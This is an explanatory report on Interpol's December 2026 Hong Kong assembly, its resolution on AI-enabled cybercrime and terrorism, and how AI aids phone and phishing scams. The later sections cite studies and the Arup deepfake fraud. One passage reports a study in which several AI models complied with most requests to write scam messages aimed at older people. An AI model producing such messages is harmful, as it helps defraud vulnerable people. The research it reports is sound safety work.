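# Interpol's December 2026 warning on AI, scams and terrorism, and the resolution its members adopted

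## Interpol and what its officials said in Hong Kong

Interpol (the International Criminal Police Organization) is an intergovernmental body through which police forces in its 196 member countries share information and ask one another for help. On 3 December 2026, the last day of its annual assembly in Hong Kong, two of its directors told reporters that artificial intelligence was making crime easier to commit, contributing to phone and online fraud, and helping terrorist groups produce propaganda. The member countries adopted a resolution the same day on the use of AI in cybercrime and terrorism.

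Interpol's staff cannot arrest or detain suspects, search houses or tap phones in any member country. National police do those things, under national law. Interpol supplies a network, with a General Secretariat at its centre. The Secretariat has its headquarters in Lyon and a second large site, the Global Complex for Innovation, in Singapore. Many of its staff are on loan from national police forces, and UNB's *INTERPOL General Assembly* mentions Hong Kong officers on secondment at both sites.

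Each member country has a National Central Bureau, an office that links its police to Interpol. If detectives in Brazil want to know who holds a bank account in Thailand, they take the request to the Brazilian bureau, which sends it to the Thai bureau over Interpol's channels. The Thai police then decide what their own law allows them to do. If a request concerns every country, the Secretariat can issue a notice, an alert that goes to all members and is colour-coded by purpose. Red notices are for wanted persons, silver for criminal assets and purple for new criminal methods.

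The General Assembly is Interpol's highest governing body. It meets once a year, and each member country has one vote. In November 2025, the Assembly met in Marrakech and elected the current president, Lucas Philippe of France, according to INTERPOL's *Together Against Crime*. The Secretary General, Valdecy Urquiza, runs the Secretariat day to day. The two directors who spoke to the press in Hong Kong work for the Secretariat. They can describe what they see and recommend action, but only the delegates vote. The resolution they adopted sets policy and is not evidence that the directors' description is right.

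### Terms

Generative AI, such as a chatbot, produces text, images, sound or video on request. A deepfake is sound, an image or video that AI has made or altered to show a person saying or doing something they did not. Most people use generative AI through a company's service, and the company can look for abuse and close accounts. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor or stop its use.

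Telecom fraud is carried out by phone call, text message or online message. In China and Hong Kong, the term covers most remote scams, and the subject is a major political issue. China launched an international alliance against telecom fraud in September 2026, 奚 and 肖 (2026) noted in *香江畔共绘全球安全“同心圆”*, their round-up of the assembly for the state news agency Xinhua. Phishing uses messages or websites that pose as a trusted body, such as a bank, to obtain passwords, card details or money. In a romance scam, the fraudster builds a false friendship or love affair before asking for money, often as an investment.

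Many of these frauds are run from scam centres, where large numbers of people work in shifts. Traffickers lure some of these workers with the promise of a well-paid job abroad and then hold them by force. INTERPOL (2025) noted, when announcing a resolution on scam centres that the Marrakech assembly adopted, that not everyone who works in one is a victim of trafficking.

An AI-enabled crime is one in which the offender used AI at some stage, even if the crime would have succeeded without it. The term covers a fraud in which a gang has a chatbot correct the spelling of an email, as well as one in which a gang uses AI to imitate a company director's voice and order a bank transfer. AI may have made no difference to the first fraud, while the second may have depended on it. Because a count of AI-enabled crimes includes both, it doesn't measure how many crimes AI caused.

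Police also use AI, and their tools make mistakes. A false positive is a case that a detection system flags wrongly, such as an honest shop's website flagged as a scam or a bystander's face matched to a suspect's.

### The assembly

Interpol's 94th General Assembly ran from 30 November to 3 December 2026 at the Hong Kong Convention and Exhibition Centre. It drew about 740 delegates from some 160 countries, according to a government press release published by LiveNews.co.nz, *Hong Kong hosts INTERPOL General Assembly for the first time* (2026). China had hosted the assembly twice before, but never in Hong Kong.

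Attendance fell short of Interpol's forecast. Urquiza told Xinhua in October that he expected more than 2,000 delegates from all 196 members (奚 and 肖, 2026, *香港开展演练确保国际刑警组织第94届全体大会顺利举行*). He may have been counting support staff and guests whom the later figure leaves out, but some 36 members still sent nobody to Hong Kong. The Marrakech assembly is a fairer comparison. INTERPOL (2025) reported that more than 800 delegates from 179 countries attended it, including 82 police chiefs.

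Besides AI, the agenda covered organised crime, fugitives, child victims, new policing methods, the Silver Notice, and Interpol's own budget and strategy. On the first day the delegates voted unanimously to make the Silver Notice, a pilot scheme since January 2025, permanent. On the last day they passed several resolutions. LiveNews.co.nz's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026), another official release, lists a common framework for catching fugitives, revised quality standards for National Central Bureaus, better protection for child victims, and the resolution on AI-enabled cybercrime and terrorism. The Xinhua round-up by 奚 and 肖 puts the Silver Notice first and gives one paragraph to the AI resolution, which urges closer police cooperation and work with AI developers.

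Delegations held nearly 400 bilateral meetings over the assembly's four days, 38 of them with Hong Kong's police. China's minister of public security, Wang Xiaohong, spoke at the opening and met the heads of the Russian, Georgian and Uzbek delegations separately. He offered closer cooperation on terrorism, drugs and telecom fraud, according to Xinhua's *国际刑警组织第94届全体大会在香港开幕 王小洪出席并致辞* (2026). The next assembly will be in Doha.

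An exhibition at the venue presented Chinese police equipment, including a traffic robot from Hangzhou that saluted visitors, and the city's government used its press releases to promote an AI system that its police had built. Hong Kong's government and mainland state media also produced a good part of the detailed reporting on the press conference, and both had reason to dwell on praise for the local force.

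### Neal Jetton on scams and hacking

Neal Jetton, Interpol's director of cybercrime, works in Singapore on loan from the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime as well as guarding presidents. In February 2026 he had already told Agence France-Presse, in a report that the Taipei Times (2026) carried, that criminals' use of AI as a weapon was "the biggest threat we're seeing".

The most solid account of Jetton's remarks on 3 December is *通过多项决议加强合作应对人工智能衍生犯罪*, a report from Hong Kong in Legal Daily, a mainland state newspaper. Jetton told the press that AI had lowered the threshold for cybercrime, that cybercrime caused huge losses worldwide, and that he expected both cybercrime and fraud to rise as AI spread further. His statement about losses covered all cybercrime, with or without AI, and Legal Daily gives no figure for the rise he expected. He then described Interpol's work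 for its members, including operations aimed specifically at AI-assisted crime.

Earlier in the year, he had said in dig.watch's *Interpol warns AI is increasing scale and accessibility of cybercrime* that chatbots and automated phishing services lower the threshold by letting people with little technical skill run online scams. A would-be fraudster once had to write a convincing message in the victim's language and build a website that looked like a bank's, or know somebody who could. Now a chatbot can draft the message, and the fraudster can rent much of the rest from other criminals.

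Besides his claim about who commits crime, Jetton has made one about how much crime each group can commit. "AI is not necessarily creating brand new crime types," he told Singapore's public broadcaster in CNA's *AI supercharging online scams across Asia, warns Interpol's cybercrime chief* (2026). In his view, it increases the scale, scope and efficiency of existing types. Bjørn Watne, Interpol's chief information security officer, similarly told the American channel CNBC in October that AI mainly adds speed and scale to established techniques, according to RYT9's *อินเตอร์โพลเตือน AI ทำให้ภัยคุกคามไซเบอร์รุนแรงขึ้น*. He said fraudsters can target many victims at once, and that better translation and more convincing online identities make their approaches harder to tell from genuine ones.

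Both claims can be true, but different evidence would support each. Police should be arresting newcomers with no technical background if AI mostly lowers the threshold, while the same organised groups should be reaching more people without adding staff if it mostly adds scale. Agence France-Presse described Interpol's main opponents as syndicates with the structure of multinational firms. Syndicates of that size could already hire translators and programmers, so the threshold was never very high for them.

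The evidence for Jetton's other reported remarks is weaker. Adam (2026), in *Interpol warns AI fuels scams, terror as members back new resolution*, reports that he named phone scams and online romance scams as frauds that AI increasingly makes possible. The item ran on a site called China Labour Bulletin Board and looks like a rewrite of other coverage, though its description of the police operations largely matches Legal Daily's. Legal Daily's reporter wrote only of "various kinds of fraud". The romance-scam remark is not out of character for Jetton, and fraud of this sort was on Interpol's agenda well before the meeting, but the report is still second-hand.

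The same goes for his comments on hacking. By Adam's account, Jetton was speaking about recent attacks in Hong Kong, where police had counted 30 in a month by hackers using AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Hit Hong Kong Government Ticketing System, Hospital and Major Firms* (2026). He warned about AI-driven penetration testing, which means probing a network for weak points as an attacker would. Companies pay specialists to test their networks this way, but criminals can use the same methods to break in. Jetton's point was that AI finds flaws so quickly that defenders have little time to repair them before the first attack.

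Jetton advised institutions to install software updates promptly and require multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, in addition to a password. Prompt updates fix known security flaws sooner. Multifactor authentication doesn't fix software flaws, but it can stop a thief who has obtained a password by phishing. Both are ordinary precautions that aren't specific to AI, which fits his view that AI speeds up familiar kinds of attacks.

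Jetton also praised his hosts, and Hong Kong's government publicised the praise. The Information Services Department's account of his meeting with the media, *香港調查網絡罪案經驗豐富* (2026; roughly, "Hong Kong is experienced in investigating cybercrime"), consists essentially of compliments. He called the city a technology hub and said its officers were well trained and their forensic work was excellent. The account does not mention AI. Legal Daily also reported the praise, and added his remark that a Hong Kong police system, Project RAPID, had helped an Interpol operation to block phishing sites.

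### María del Carmen Muñoz González on terrorism

According to Legal Daily, Interpol's director of counter-terrorism, María del Carmen Muñoz González, said that terrorist organisations can now use AI to help with propaganda and recruitment, for example by making large numbers of extremist images and videos. According to Adam, they are already doing so and are also using AI to target audiences online.

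The difference between "can" and "are" matters because anybody who has used an image generator can confirm what the technology allows, but showing that particular groups use it this way requires specific cases. Muñoz González may well have said both, since the two reports are summaries and one is a translation. Neither report names a group or identifies a piece of propaganda that she attributed to AI.

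She did give one concrete case. In a joint operation, police from 11 countries used AI to go through more than 100,000 images and found an extremist group that was recruiting young people online and planning to attack a school in Southeast Asia. The investigation was still open in December. Neither account says the plotters used AI to plan the attack, choose the school or find recruits, though a reader who sees the plot a few lines below a headline about AI fuelling "terror" could easily assume so.

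Adam's opening sentences describe AI as aiding terrorist propaganda, which is more exact than the headline. The reported remarks go no further. Propaganda and recruitment can lead to violence, and police have good reason to watch both, but Muñoz González described no attack that terrorists had carried out with AI.

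## What the resolution asks for and what force it has

In the resolution, the delegates recommended that police build up their ability to deal with AI-enabled crime, share more intelligence about it, use Interpol's notices and work with technology companies. The requests are broad, and a country that ignores them faces no penalty.

Interpol publishes its Assembly's resolutions as numbered files, and those from Hong Kong should carry numbers beginning GA-2026-94-RES. The text of the AI resolution does not appear to have been public two days after the vote. INTERPOL (2026), a statement on the assembly's results, lists it among the key resolutions, which confirms that delegates adopted it. Readers have to rely on Xinhua and other press reports for its contents.

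奚 and 肖 describe the resolution in two sentences of their round-up for Xinhua. They report that the delegates decided to strengthen international police cooperation against crime and terrorism that involve AI, and recommended several ways to do so. Adam reports much of the same, adds the request about notices, and is the only source for a vote count.

Summaries this short can lose a resolution's original verbs, which affect its force. An Interpol resolution opens with the Assembly's reasons, then sets out what the Assembly decides or asks for. INTERPOL's *Driving investigative responses to better prevent the impact of terrorism* (2024), for example, starts by "considering" the terrorist threat and "emphasizing" the need for a global strategy. In the second part of a resolution, "decides" is much stronger than "encourages". In Xinhua's Chinese report, the delegates "decided" on closer cooperation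 in general but only "recommended" the specific steps. Those verbs may follow the official wording, or the reporters may have chosen them.

### The four requests

The delegates recommended that members strengthen the technical and organisational capacity of their police, with Interpol's support. A fraud squad might need technical help such as software for examining seized phones, or an analyst who can judge whether a recorded voice is real. Organisational capacity is about who does what. Suppose a victim reports a fake video call at a local police station. Better software will not get the victim's money back if the officer at the desk doesn't know which unit handles such cases, or if that unit takes a month to ask a foreign bank for its records.

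Interpol's support will probably consist largely of training and advice. On the day of the vote, its Secretary General and Hong Kong's police commissioner signed an agreement that brings the city's police academy into the INTERPOL Global Academy Network as a training partner, LiveNews.co.nz reported. Interpol also has a cybercrime expert group, CyberEX, made up of officers on loan from national forces. But Xinhua's summary of the resolution contains no figure for how many officers Interpol should train and no indication of who would pay for the equipment. A country with a well-funded cybercrime unit can act on this request far more easily than one whose police lack computers.

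Wider sharing of intelligence would help most with fraud that crosses borders. A gang that uses a chatbot to write to people in six languages may leave a handful of complaints in each of six countries, all about modest losses and perhaps too few to justify a full investigation by any one police force. If the six forces compare the bank accounts that received the victims' money, they may find they are all looking for the same people.

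奚 and 肖 do not specify what kinds of intelligence members should share, how quickly, or under what privacy rules. Privacy rules are often the main obstacle. Police in one country may be free to give a foreign force the name of an account holder, while police in another need a court order first. A recommendation to share more does not change either country's law. At the same session, the delegates took a more formal step by approving a cooperation agreement between Interpol and the European Union, which INTERPOL (2026) presented as a way to improve the exchange of information.

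The request about notices appears in Adam's account but not in Xinhua's. Purple notices, which cover new criminal methods, would be the obvious choice for an unfamiliar kind of voice-cloning fraud. Red and silver notices work the same way whether or not a suspect used AI. Members could already issue all of these before the vote, so the request in effect encourages them to use an existing tool more often.

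The request most specific to AI is for cooperation with technology companies and AI developers, which according to Xinhua is meant to improve detection of these crimes and action against them. Police and developers hold different parts of the evidence. A victim of a romance scam can show detectives the messages she received, but usually can't tell them which program wrote them. The company behind a chatbot may be able to see that one account produced hundreds of similar love letters in an afternoon, but not whether anybody lost money. By sharing what they have, police and the company might connect the account to the victims.

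This works only if the company has records. A gang that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves none with the developer. Police could still seek help from the messaging service or dating site the gang used to reach its victims, and Xinhua's wording covers technology companies in general as well as AI developers.

### The vote

Adam reports that members adopted the resolution by 106 votes to one. No independent source confirms the figures. METROHK.com.hk's *國際刑警警告人工智能助長罪案與恐怖主義* (2026) describes the result as a large majority, but it is a Chinese version of Adam's story, published at the same second. Xinhua provides some indirect support, because 奚 and 肖 described the vote on the Silver Notice as unanimous but did not say the same of the AI resolution a few paragraphs later. That fits a vote with at least one country against.

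The country that voted no has not been identified, and the official text probably won't name it. Interpol's resolutions end with the vote count and the number of abstentions, but don't show how each country voted. The delegation may have objected to working with AI companies or to a phrase about terrorism, or it may have voted no by mistake, so this single vote is poor evidence of organised opposition.

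The 106 votes in favour came from 54% of Interpol's 196 members and about two-thirds of the roughly 160 countries that attended. About 50 delegations therefore came to Hong Kong but voted neither for nor against. Some may have abstained and others missed the vote, which took place on the last day.

None of this is unusual by the standards of the previous year's assembly in Marrakech. The table compares the AI vote with three from 2025, using INTERPOL's figure of 179 countries attending that year.

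| Subject of the vote | For | Against | Share of all members in favour | Share of attending countries in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Notice pilot, 2025 | 127 | 0 | 65% | 71% |
| Procedure, 2025 | 125 | 1 | 64% | 70% |
| Staff rules, 2025 | 105 | 0 | 54% | 59% |
| AI-enabled cybercrime and terrorism, 2026 | 106 | 1 | 54% | about 66% |

Even on the popular Silver Notice pilot, more than a quarter of the countries at the assembly took no part in the vote. Red Notice Monitor's *At 2025 General Assembly INTERPOL releases four approved resolutions* reports four abstentions, which makes 131 participants out of 179. The AI resolution did somewhat worse than the pilot and somewhat better than the staff rules. One country voted against it, as had also happened in the vote on procedure. Adam's phrase "overwhelmingly adopted" fairly describes the votes cast, 99% of which were in favour, but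 it would be misleading as a description of the membership, since nearly half of Interpol's members did not vote for the resolution.

### What members must do

Article 8 of Interpol's Constitution gives the Assembly the power to establish principles and decide on general measures for reaching the organisation's goals. INTERPOL (2025) cited this power in the resolution on its current strategy. The same article allows the Assembly to make recommendations to members. Article 9 requires members to do all within their power to carry out the Assembly's decisions, as far as this is compatible with their own obligations.

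That is a real duty with a large exception. Article 31 has a similar exception. It calls for members' "constant and active co-operation", but only as far as their national legislation permits, as INTERPOL (2025) noted in a resolution on the organisation's privileges and immunities. If a country's law requires a judge to approve the release of a suspect's messages, its police still need that approval after the vote in Hong Kong, and its parliament does not have to change the law.

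It is also unclear whether a recommendation counts as a decision under Article 9. If the delegates only recommended that members work with AI developers, as Xinhua's wording suggests, a government can say that it has considered the advice and has other priorities. Arguably, Article 9 covers the resolution as a whole, and members must at least make an honest attempt to carry it out. Even then, a few meetings and a training course might satisfy the duty, because the requests, as Xinhua reports them, have no deadline or measure of success. The Constitution provides no penalty for members that do less.

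The resolution places no duty on AI companies. Interpol's members are countries, and the delegates addressed their recommendations to those countries. Police can ask a developer for help, or use whatever powers their national law gives them to demand it. A government that wanted developers to report suspected fraud would have to pass a law requiring it, and could do so without an Interpol resolution.

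The Assembly has much firmer control over Interpol itself. According to INTERPOL's *Committee on the Processing of Data* (2025), the Assembly turned a working group on data into a standing committee in 2019. That didn't need any national parliament's approval, and making the Silver Notice permanent likewise took only the delegates' vote. The Silver Notice is the first new colour-coded notice in more than 20 years, according to INTERPOL (2026). Chan Hak-kan, a Hong Kong legislator, told Xinhua that victims of cross-border phone and online fraud would have a much better chance of recovering their money. He was talking about the Silver Notice, not the AI resolution that the delegates had also just adopted.

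The General Secretariat is responsible for carrying out the Assembly's decisions. It can cite the AI resolution when it organises a course, invites countries to a joint operation or approaches a developer, but it can't order a police force to take part. Some of this work, such as the operations against AI-assisted crime that Jetton described, was under way before the vote. He also mentioned fuller use of Interpol's channels, according to Legal Daily.

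### From the text to a police unit

Suppose Peru wants to act on the request for wider intelligence sharing. The Secretariat would send the text to the National Central Bureau in Lima, which would pass it to the leadership of the national police. Police lawyers would have to check what information about suspects and victims the force may send abroad. Commanders would then pick a unit, most likely the one that investigates online fraud, and turn the general recommendation into a specific instruction for its detectives. Detectives might have to note the caller's number and the receiving bank account whenever a victim reports a suspected voice clone, and send both to the bureau the same day.

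After that, a detective in Arequipa who took such a complaint would forward the details to the bureau in Lima, which would check that they were complete and pass them to its counterpart in the country where the money had gone.

The process can stall at any of these points. The lawyers may object, the commander may have no detectives to spare, or the bureau may be slow. Every request passes through the bureau, so a slow one can delay a whole country's police. The delegates adopted revised quality standards for these bureaus the same day. Those standards could improve the exchange of intelligence about AI-enabled fraud more than the AI resolution does, although Legal Daily mentions the revision without giving details.

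### Whether such resolutions matter

The main reason to take the resolution seriously is its use inside Interpol and national police forces. The vote by 106 countries gives the Secretariat a mandate, and staff who want to expand AI training can cite it when they compete with other departments for money. The head of a national cybercrime unit can likewise cite it when asking their finance ministry for funding.

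The resolution probably brings no money, because the Assembly adopts Interpol's programme and budget separately. INTERPOL's *General Assembly*, a list of past resolutions, includes a 2025 resolution with the budget for 2026 and indications for the following two years. Delegates in Hong Kong considered the budget at the same session as the AI resolution, so the first budget the Secretariat can draft after the resolution's adoption will go to the assembly in Doha in 2027. New spending on AI training in that budget, or a named project with developers, would be good evidence that the resolution had made a difference.

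The resolution fits into a longer plan, Interpol's Strategic Framework 2026–2030, which delegates unanimously endorsed in Marrakech. Interpol drew up the framework after long and wide consultations with members and partners, and linked it to threats ranging from cyber fraud and human trafficking to illicit finance and scam centres. The AI resolution came in the plan's first year. It gives the Secretariat a reason to devote more of its cyber fraud work to AI without reopening the framework.

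A proposal at Interpol can become something police use. The Silver Notice began as one member's initiative, according to Philippe, and went through a strict trial before the Assembly made it permanent. Red Notice Monitor, a website that follows abuses of Interpol's alerts, correctly predicted that outcome after the 2025 vote. But Interpol could test the Silver Notice because it was a specific tool. Judging by the press reports, the AI resolution contains nothing that could be tested in the same way.

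Ted Bromund, an American analyst who writes about Interpol, doubts the value of its strategy papers. In Red Notice Monitor's *2025 INTERPOL General Assembly closes with vital election outcome*, he said Interpol had never lacked them and complained that "they tend to contain virtually everything". Its strategic framework at the time had 17 priorities. He argued that it is hard to have a true strategy with so many, and attributed the number to the need to win every member's support.

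Bromund was writing a year before the AI resolution, and his count of 17 seems to refer to the framework before the 2026–2030 one, but his criticism still applies. Delegates adopted a resolution on terrorism in 2024, then one on scam centres and another supporting the UN Convention against Cybercrime in 2025. In 2026 they returned to cybercrime and terrorism, this time linking them through AI. A police chief who tried to follow all four resolutions would have a long list of overlapping recommendations and little help in deciding which to carry out first. Different units also tend to handle terrorism and online fraud, so a resolution that covers both may not give either unit a clear task.

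Broad wording makes agreement easier among Interpol's members, which include countries that are hostile to one another and have very different laws on privacy and speech. If the resolution had asked each country to appoint a contact for AI developers by June, compliance would have been easier to check, but the resolution might have been harder to pass. Because almost any country can vote for the broad version and then choose what to do, the size of the majority is a weak guide to how much police work will follow.

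Some of that work may depend more on personal contacts than on documents. Graeme Biggar, the head of Britain's National Crime Agency, told Legal Daily that the assembly gave members a chance to talk and that this helped countries build understanding and trust. For example, a British investigator who needs a bank record from Bangkok may get it sooner by asking an officer she met in Hong Kong than by citing a resolution.

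## How AI is used in phone and message scams

Many phone and message scams succeed within minutes or days. The fraudster poses as a bank, an official, a relative or an employer, gives an urgent reason for a payment and breaks off contact once the money arrives. Hong Kong police recorded 3,766 phone scams from January to May 2026, according to *Hong Kong police arrest 61 in crackdown on phone scams* (Yau, 2026). Most of the cases that led to the 61 arrests were "guess who I am" scams, in which the caller gets the victim to suggest a name and then claims to be that person. This trick is older than voice cloning and works without it.

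### From choosing a target to collecting the money

Suppose a gang plans to pose as the son of Mrs Lau, a retired teacher in Hong Kong, and ask her for money. It first needs her phone number and some facts about the family. Gangs have long bought lists of numbers or dialled at random, and callers who know nothing about the person who answers can open with "guess who I am". Given a name or an email address, AI software can search the web, discard pages about other people and summarise the rest, which might include the son's employer and a video of him speaking at a conference. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of this kind, whose profiles were accurate in 88% of cases.

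The method depends on what is online about the target. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) could link public information to the email addresses of only 52% of staff at a German university. There may well be less information online about a retired teacher than about a lecturer.

The gang then has to contact Mrs Lau. A chatbot can write the opening message in Cantonese, English or Tagalog and word every copy differently. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) points out that this variation makes spam filters that look for known phrases less effective. The gang still needs phone numbers, SIM cards or hijacked accounts to send the messages.

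Posing as an authority can be enough to deceive people at this stage, and it doesn't require AI. *Hong Kong, mainland police smash HK$16.8 million cross-border phishing syndicate* (Lam, 2026) describes a gang that posed as government services, including the Water Supplies Department. *Scammers posing as police dupe 42 mainland students in Hong Kong* (Lo, 2026) reports that fake police officers deceived 42 students from mainland China and tricked one of them, aged 21, into staging her own abduction in Thailand.

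AI helps fraudsters more when they have to impersonate a particular person. In July 2026, a Hong Kong man received WhatsApp voice messages from his father's account, which thieves had taken over. The voice and manner of speaking seemed to be his father's. He sent HK$1 million for a friend who supposedly needed it, then another HK$2 million, and kept paying into various accounts until his savings were gone. He lost more than HK$10 million and learned of the fraud only when the police contacted him, according to *香港有騙徒偽裝受害者父親發訊息詐騙千萬港元* (Hong Kong China News Agency, 2026).

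The headline of TechRadar's *‘Do not blindly trust voice messages’* attributes the messages to AI, but the police warned only that fraudsters may use AI to fake the voices of people close to a victim. Voice cloning is still a guess, though a plausible one, because a stolen account can contain plenty of old voice messages to copy.

AI contributes least at the payment stage. If Mrs Lau agrees to pay, the gang needs an account to receive the money and has to move it on before a bank freezes it. Gangs use "mules", people who lend or sell their bank accounts, and need a steady supply of them because banks close accounts that victims report. In June 2026, Hong Kong police arrested 69 people aged 18 to 60 over accounts that had handled HK$200 million, mostly from investment scams (Yu, 2026, *Hong Kong police arrest 69 over laundering HK$200m from cross-border fraud*). A gang that uses AI to deceive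 ten times as many people will need many more mules.

### Cloned voices, swapped faces and translated text

Engineers build a voice-cloning system by training a model on recordings of many speakers. The model then uses a short sample of one person's speech to compute numbers that describe the voice, including its pitch and tone colour. The user types a sentence the person never said, and the model generates a recording of it in a voice that matches those numbers.

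*When voices can be cloned* distinguishes this typed method from voice conversion, which keeps a speaker's words but changes the sound of the voice. Conversion suits a live call better because the fraudster can answer questions by talking. Neither method is expensive. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) mentions a commercial service that cost as little as $5 a month.

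Face-swapping software locates the fraudster's face in each video frame, measures its position and expression, and draws another person's face in the same pose. On a live call, it has only a fraction of a second to do this. Older systems often left visible flaws when the speaker turned sideways or passed a hand across the face. Looking for such flaws is a poor defence, because the software keeps improving and a fraudster can play a prepared video instead of swapping faces live.

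Machine translation has removed an even older warning sign. Banks used to tell customers to watch for bad spelling and odd grammar, which often came from fraudsters writing in a language they barely knew. Language models trained on text in many languages can now turn a rough note into fluent German with the right greeting and level of politeness. Good writing is therefore no longer evidence that a message is genuine, although clumsy writing is still a reason for suspicion.

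### How well AI-written phishing works

Researchers usually test phishing by sending harmless imitations and counting how many people click on the link. Fredrik Heiding of Harvard has run several of these experiments. In the first, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues emailed 112 volunteers. Emails written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, drew clicks from 30–44% of recipients, compared with 19–28% for generic phishing emails. Emails written by people following a set of rules for deceptive emails drew clicks from 69–79%.

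AI had caught up with human experts by the next year, at least in a test of similar size. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports on 101 volunteers in four groups. Generic emails got clicks from 12%, while emails by human experts and emails that AI had researched and written on its own each got clicks from 54%. When a person helped the AI, the rate rose only to 56%. Heiding and colleagues published the journal version in June 2026, but AI's 54% comes from 2024 models. The tie with human experts is rough, because the groups averaged about 25 people and one click could move a group's rate by four percentage points.

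Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger test on 7,741 staff at TU Braunschweig, as part of the university's security training. They used open-weight models on their own computers. The software searched the web for each address, then wrote a profile of the person and an email to match, for about three cents. A researcher with expertise in phishing wrote to another 100 staff by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

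| Test | Generic phishing | Targeted, written by AI | Written by skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 volunteers, published 2023 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| 101 volunteers, published 2024 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| 7,741 university staff, published 2026 | 3.7–4.1% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The rates in Braunschweig were much lower, partly because the university had warned its staff of a phishing exercise a week earlier. The university also let the emails through its spam filter, which helped the attackers. The researcher's emails still succeeded more than twice as often as the AI's. But at seven minutes each, writing to all 3,310 people who got an AI email would have taken that researcher about 386 hours, or roughly ten working weeks.

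AI personalisation probably raised the click rate by less than the near-tripling that Czybik and colleagues report. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while most of those who got a generic one had none. Among staff who did have public information, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on generic emails, depending on the group. Comparing similar people therefore suggests a smaller gain, though still a worthwhile one for a criminal paying three cents an email.

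More information about a target didn't always help. Staff with the longest profiles were the least likely to click. They may have been warier, or the AI may have used the long profiles poorly. A survey in *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. GPT-4o wrote emails to 180 American workers using increasing amounts of detail about their jobs. Each added level of detail raised the average rating by only 2.4 points out of 100. Details that fitted a worker's routine made an email more convincing, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The workers knew that every email was fake, so the survey shows how believable they found the emails, not how they would respond to one at work.

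Older people are frequent targets of these scams. Working with Reuters journalists, Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, with each person receiving one to three. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link, which is one click for every 22 emails. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails, so they may have been more careful than usual. The study also did not compare the AI-written emails with emails written by people, so it cannot show that AI made them more effective.

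The same researchers asked six AI models to write scam messages aimed at older people. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 complied least often. The other four each complied at least 70% of the time with at least one type of request. Developers have since released newer models, whose safeguards may be better or worse, but a gang can choose the most compliant model available, including an open-weight one.

These experiments all used models that are now outdated, so they are more likely to understate than to overstate what AI can write today. The clearest change since 2023 is that the software does more of the work. In the first experiment, GPT-4 wrote an email from a few facts about the recipient. In the third, open-weight models found the facts, chose a suitable false sender and wrote thousands of emails. People checked the emails for offensive content and removed only four. None of the experiments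 measured how many people who clicked would have gone on to give away a password or money.

### Whether listeners can recognise a cloned voice

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial service, using two recordings of each person. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same speaker. When one clip was a real voice and the other was its clone, listeners said "same" about 80% of the time. They rarely said this when the clips came from two different people with similar voices.

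Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real or AI. They identified 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They also mistook about a third of the real voices for AI, so people who try to detect fake callers by ear will sometimes hang up on real ones.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a larger and newer study, collected judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners matched a clone with a real recording of the same person 59% of the time. That is lower than the earlier 80%, but the clones still did well, since listeners matched two real recordings of the same person only 69% of the time. People sound different from one interview to the next, and listeners often took the difference for a change of speaker.

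Most of these judgments were about unfamiliar voices. Mrs Lau knows her son's voice, but that may not help her much. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who knew a professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as fake in only 37% of cases. However, the experiment involved only one professor, and the review notes that accuracy varies dramatically between studies.

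*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 listeners could tell human voices from AI voices in the opening lines of scam calls. They were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They listened for pauses, "um"s and emotion, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into the human and AI versions. The study had only two human speakers and used stock AI voices instead of clones, so the exact figure means little. The results are better evidence that hesitation is no longer a reliable sign of a human voice.

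Training people to recognize fake voices has produced mixed results. In an earlier experiment with English and Mandarin speech, listeners spotted 73% of the fakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses but not their accuracy. The review that cites the professor's clone also mentions a study in which training helped.

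Real calls may be harder or easier to judge than these tests. A frightened mother on a poor line isn't listening for signs of AI, so she may do worse than a volunteer with headphones. But she can ask her caller what they ate at New Year, while the volunteers couldn't question the recordings they heard.

### The Arup fraud

The best-known deepfake payment fraud took place in Hong Kong in January 2024. The victim was Arup, a British engineering and design firm with more than 18,000 employees. A finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The message said he had to carry out a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post.

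The employee was suspicious at first, but he was reassured when he joined a video conference and saw the finance chief and several other people who looked and sounded like colleagues he knew. Over about a week, he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million).

He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters, Dezeen reported. Police received a report on 29 January and announced the case the following Sunday without naming the company, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). Arup identified itself as the victim in May and confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images, Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20 million* reported. The company said the fraud had not compromised its internal systems or affected its financial stability. Police had made no arrests by then.

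How the criminals made the video is less certain. Tech Monitor reported that a police officer named Chan said he believed they had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add fake voices. If he was right, the other participants in the meeting were essentially prerecorded, and the criminals did not need to swap faces live. They could give orders but would have had trouble answering an unexpected question.

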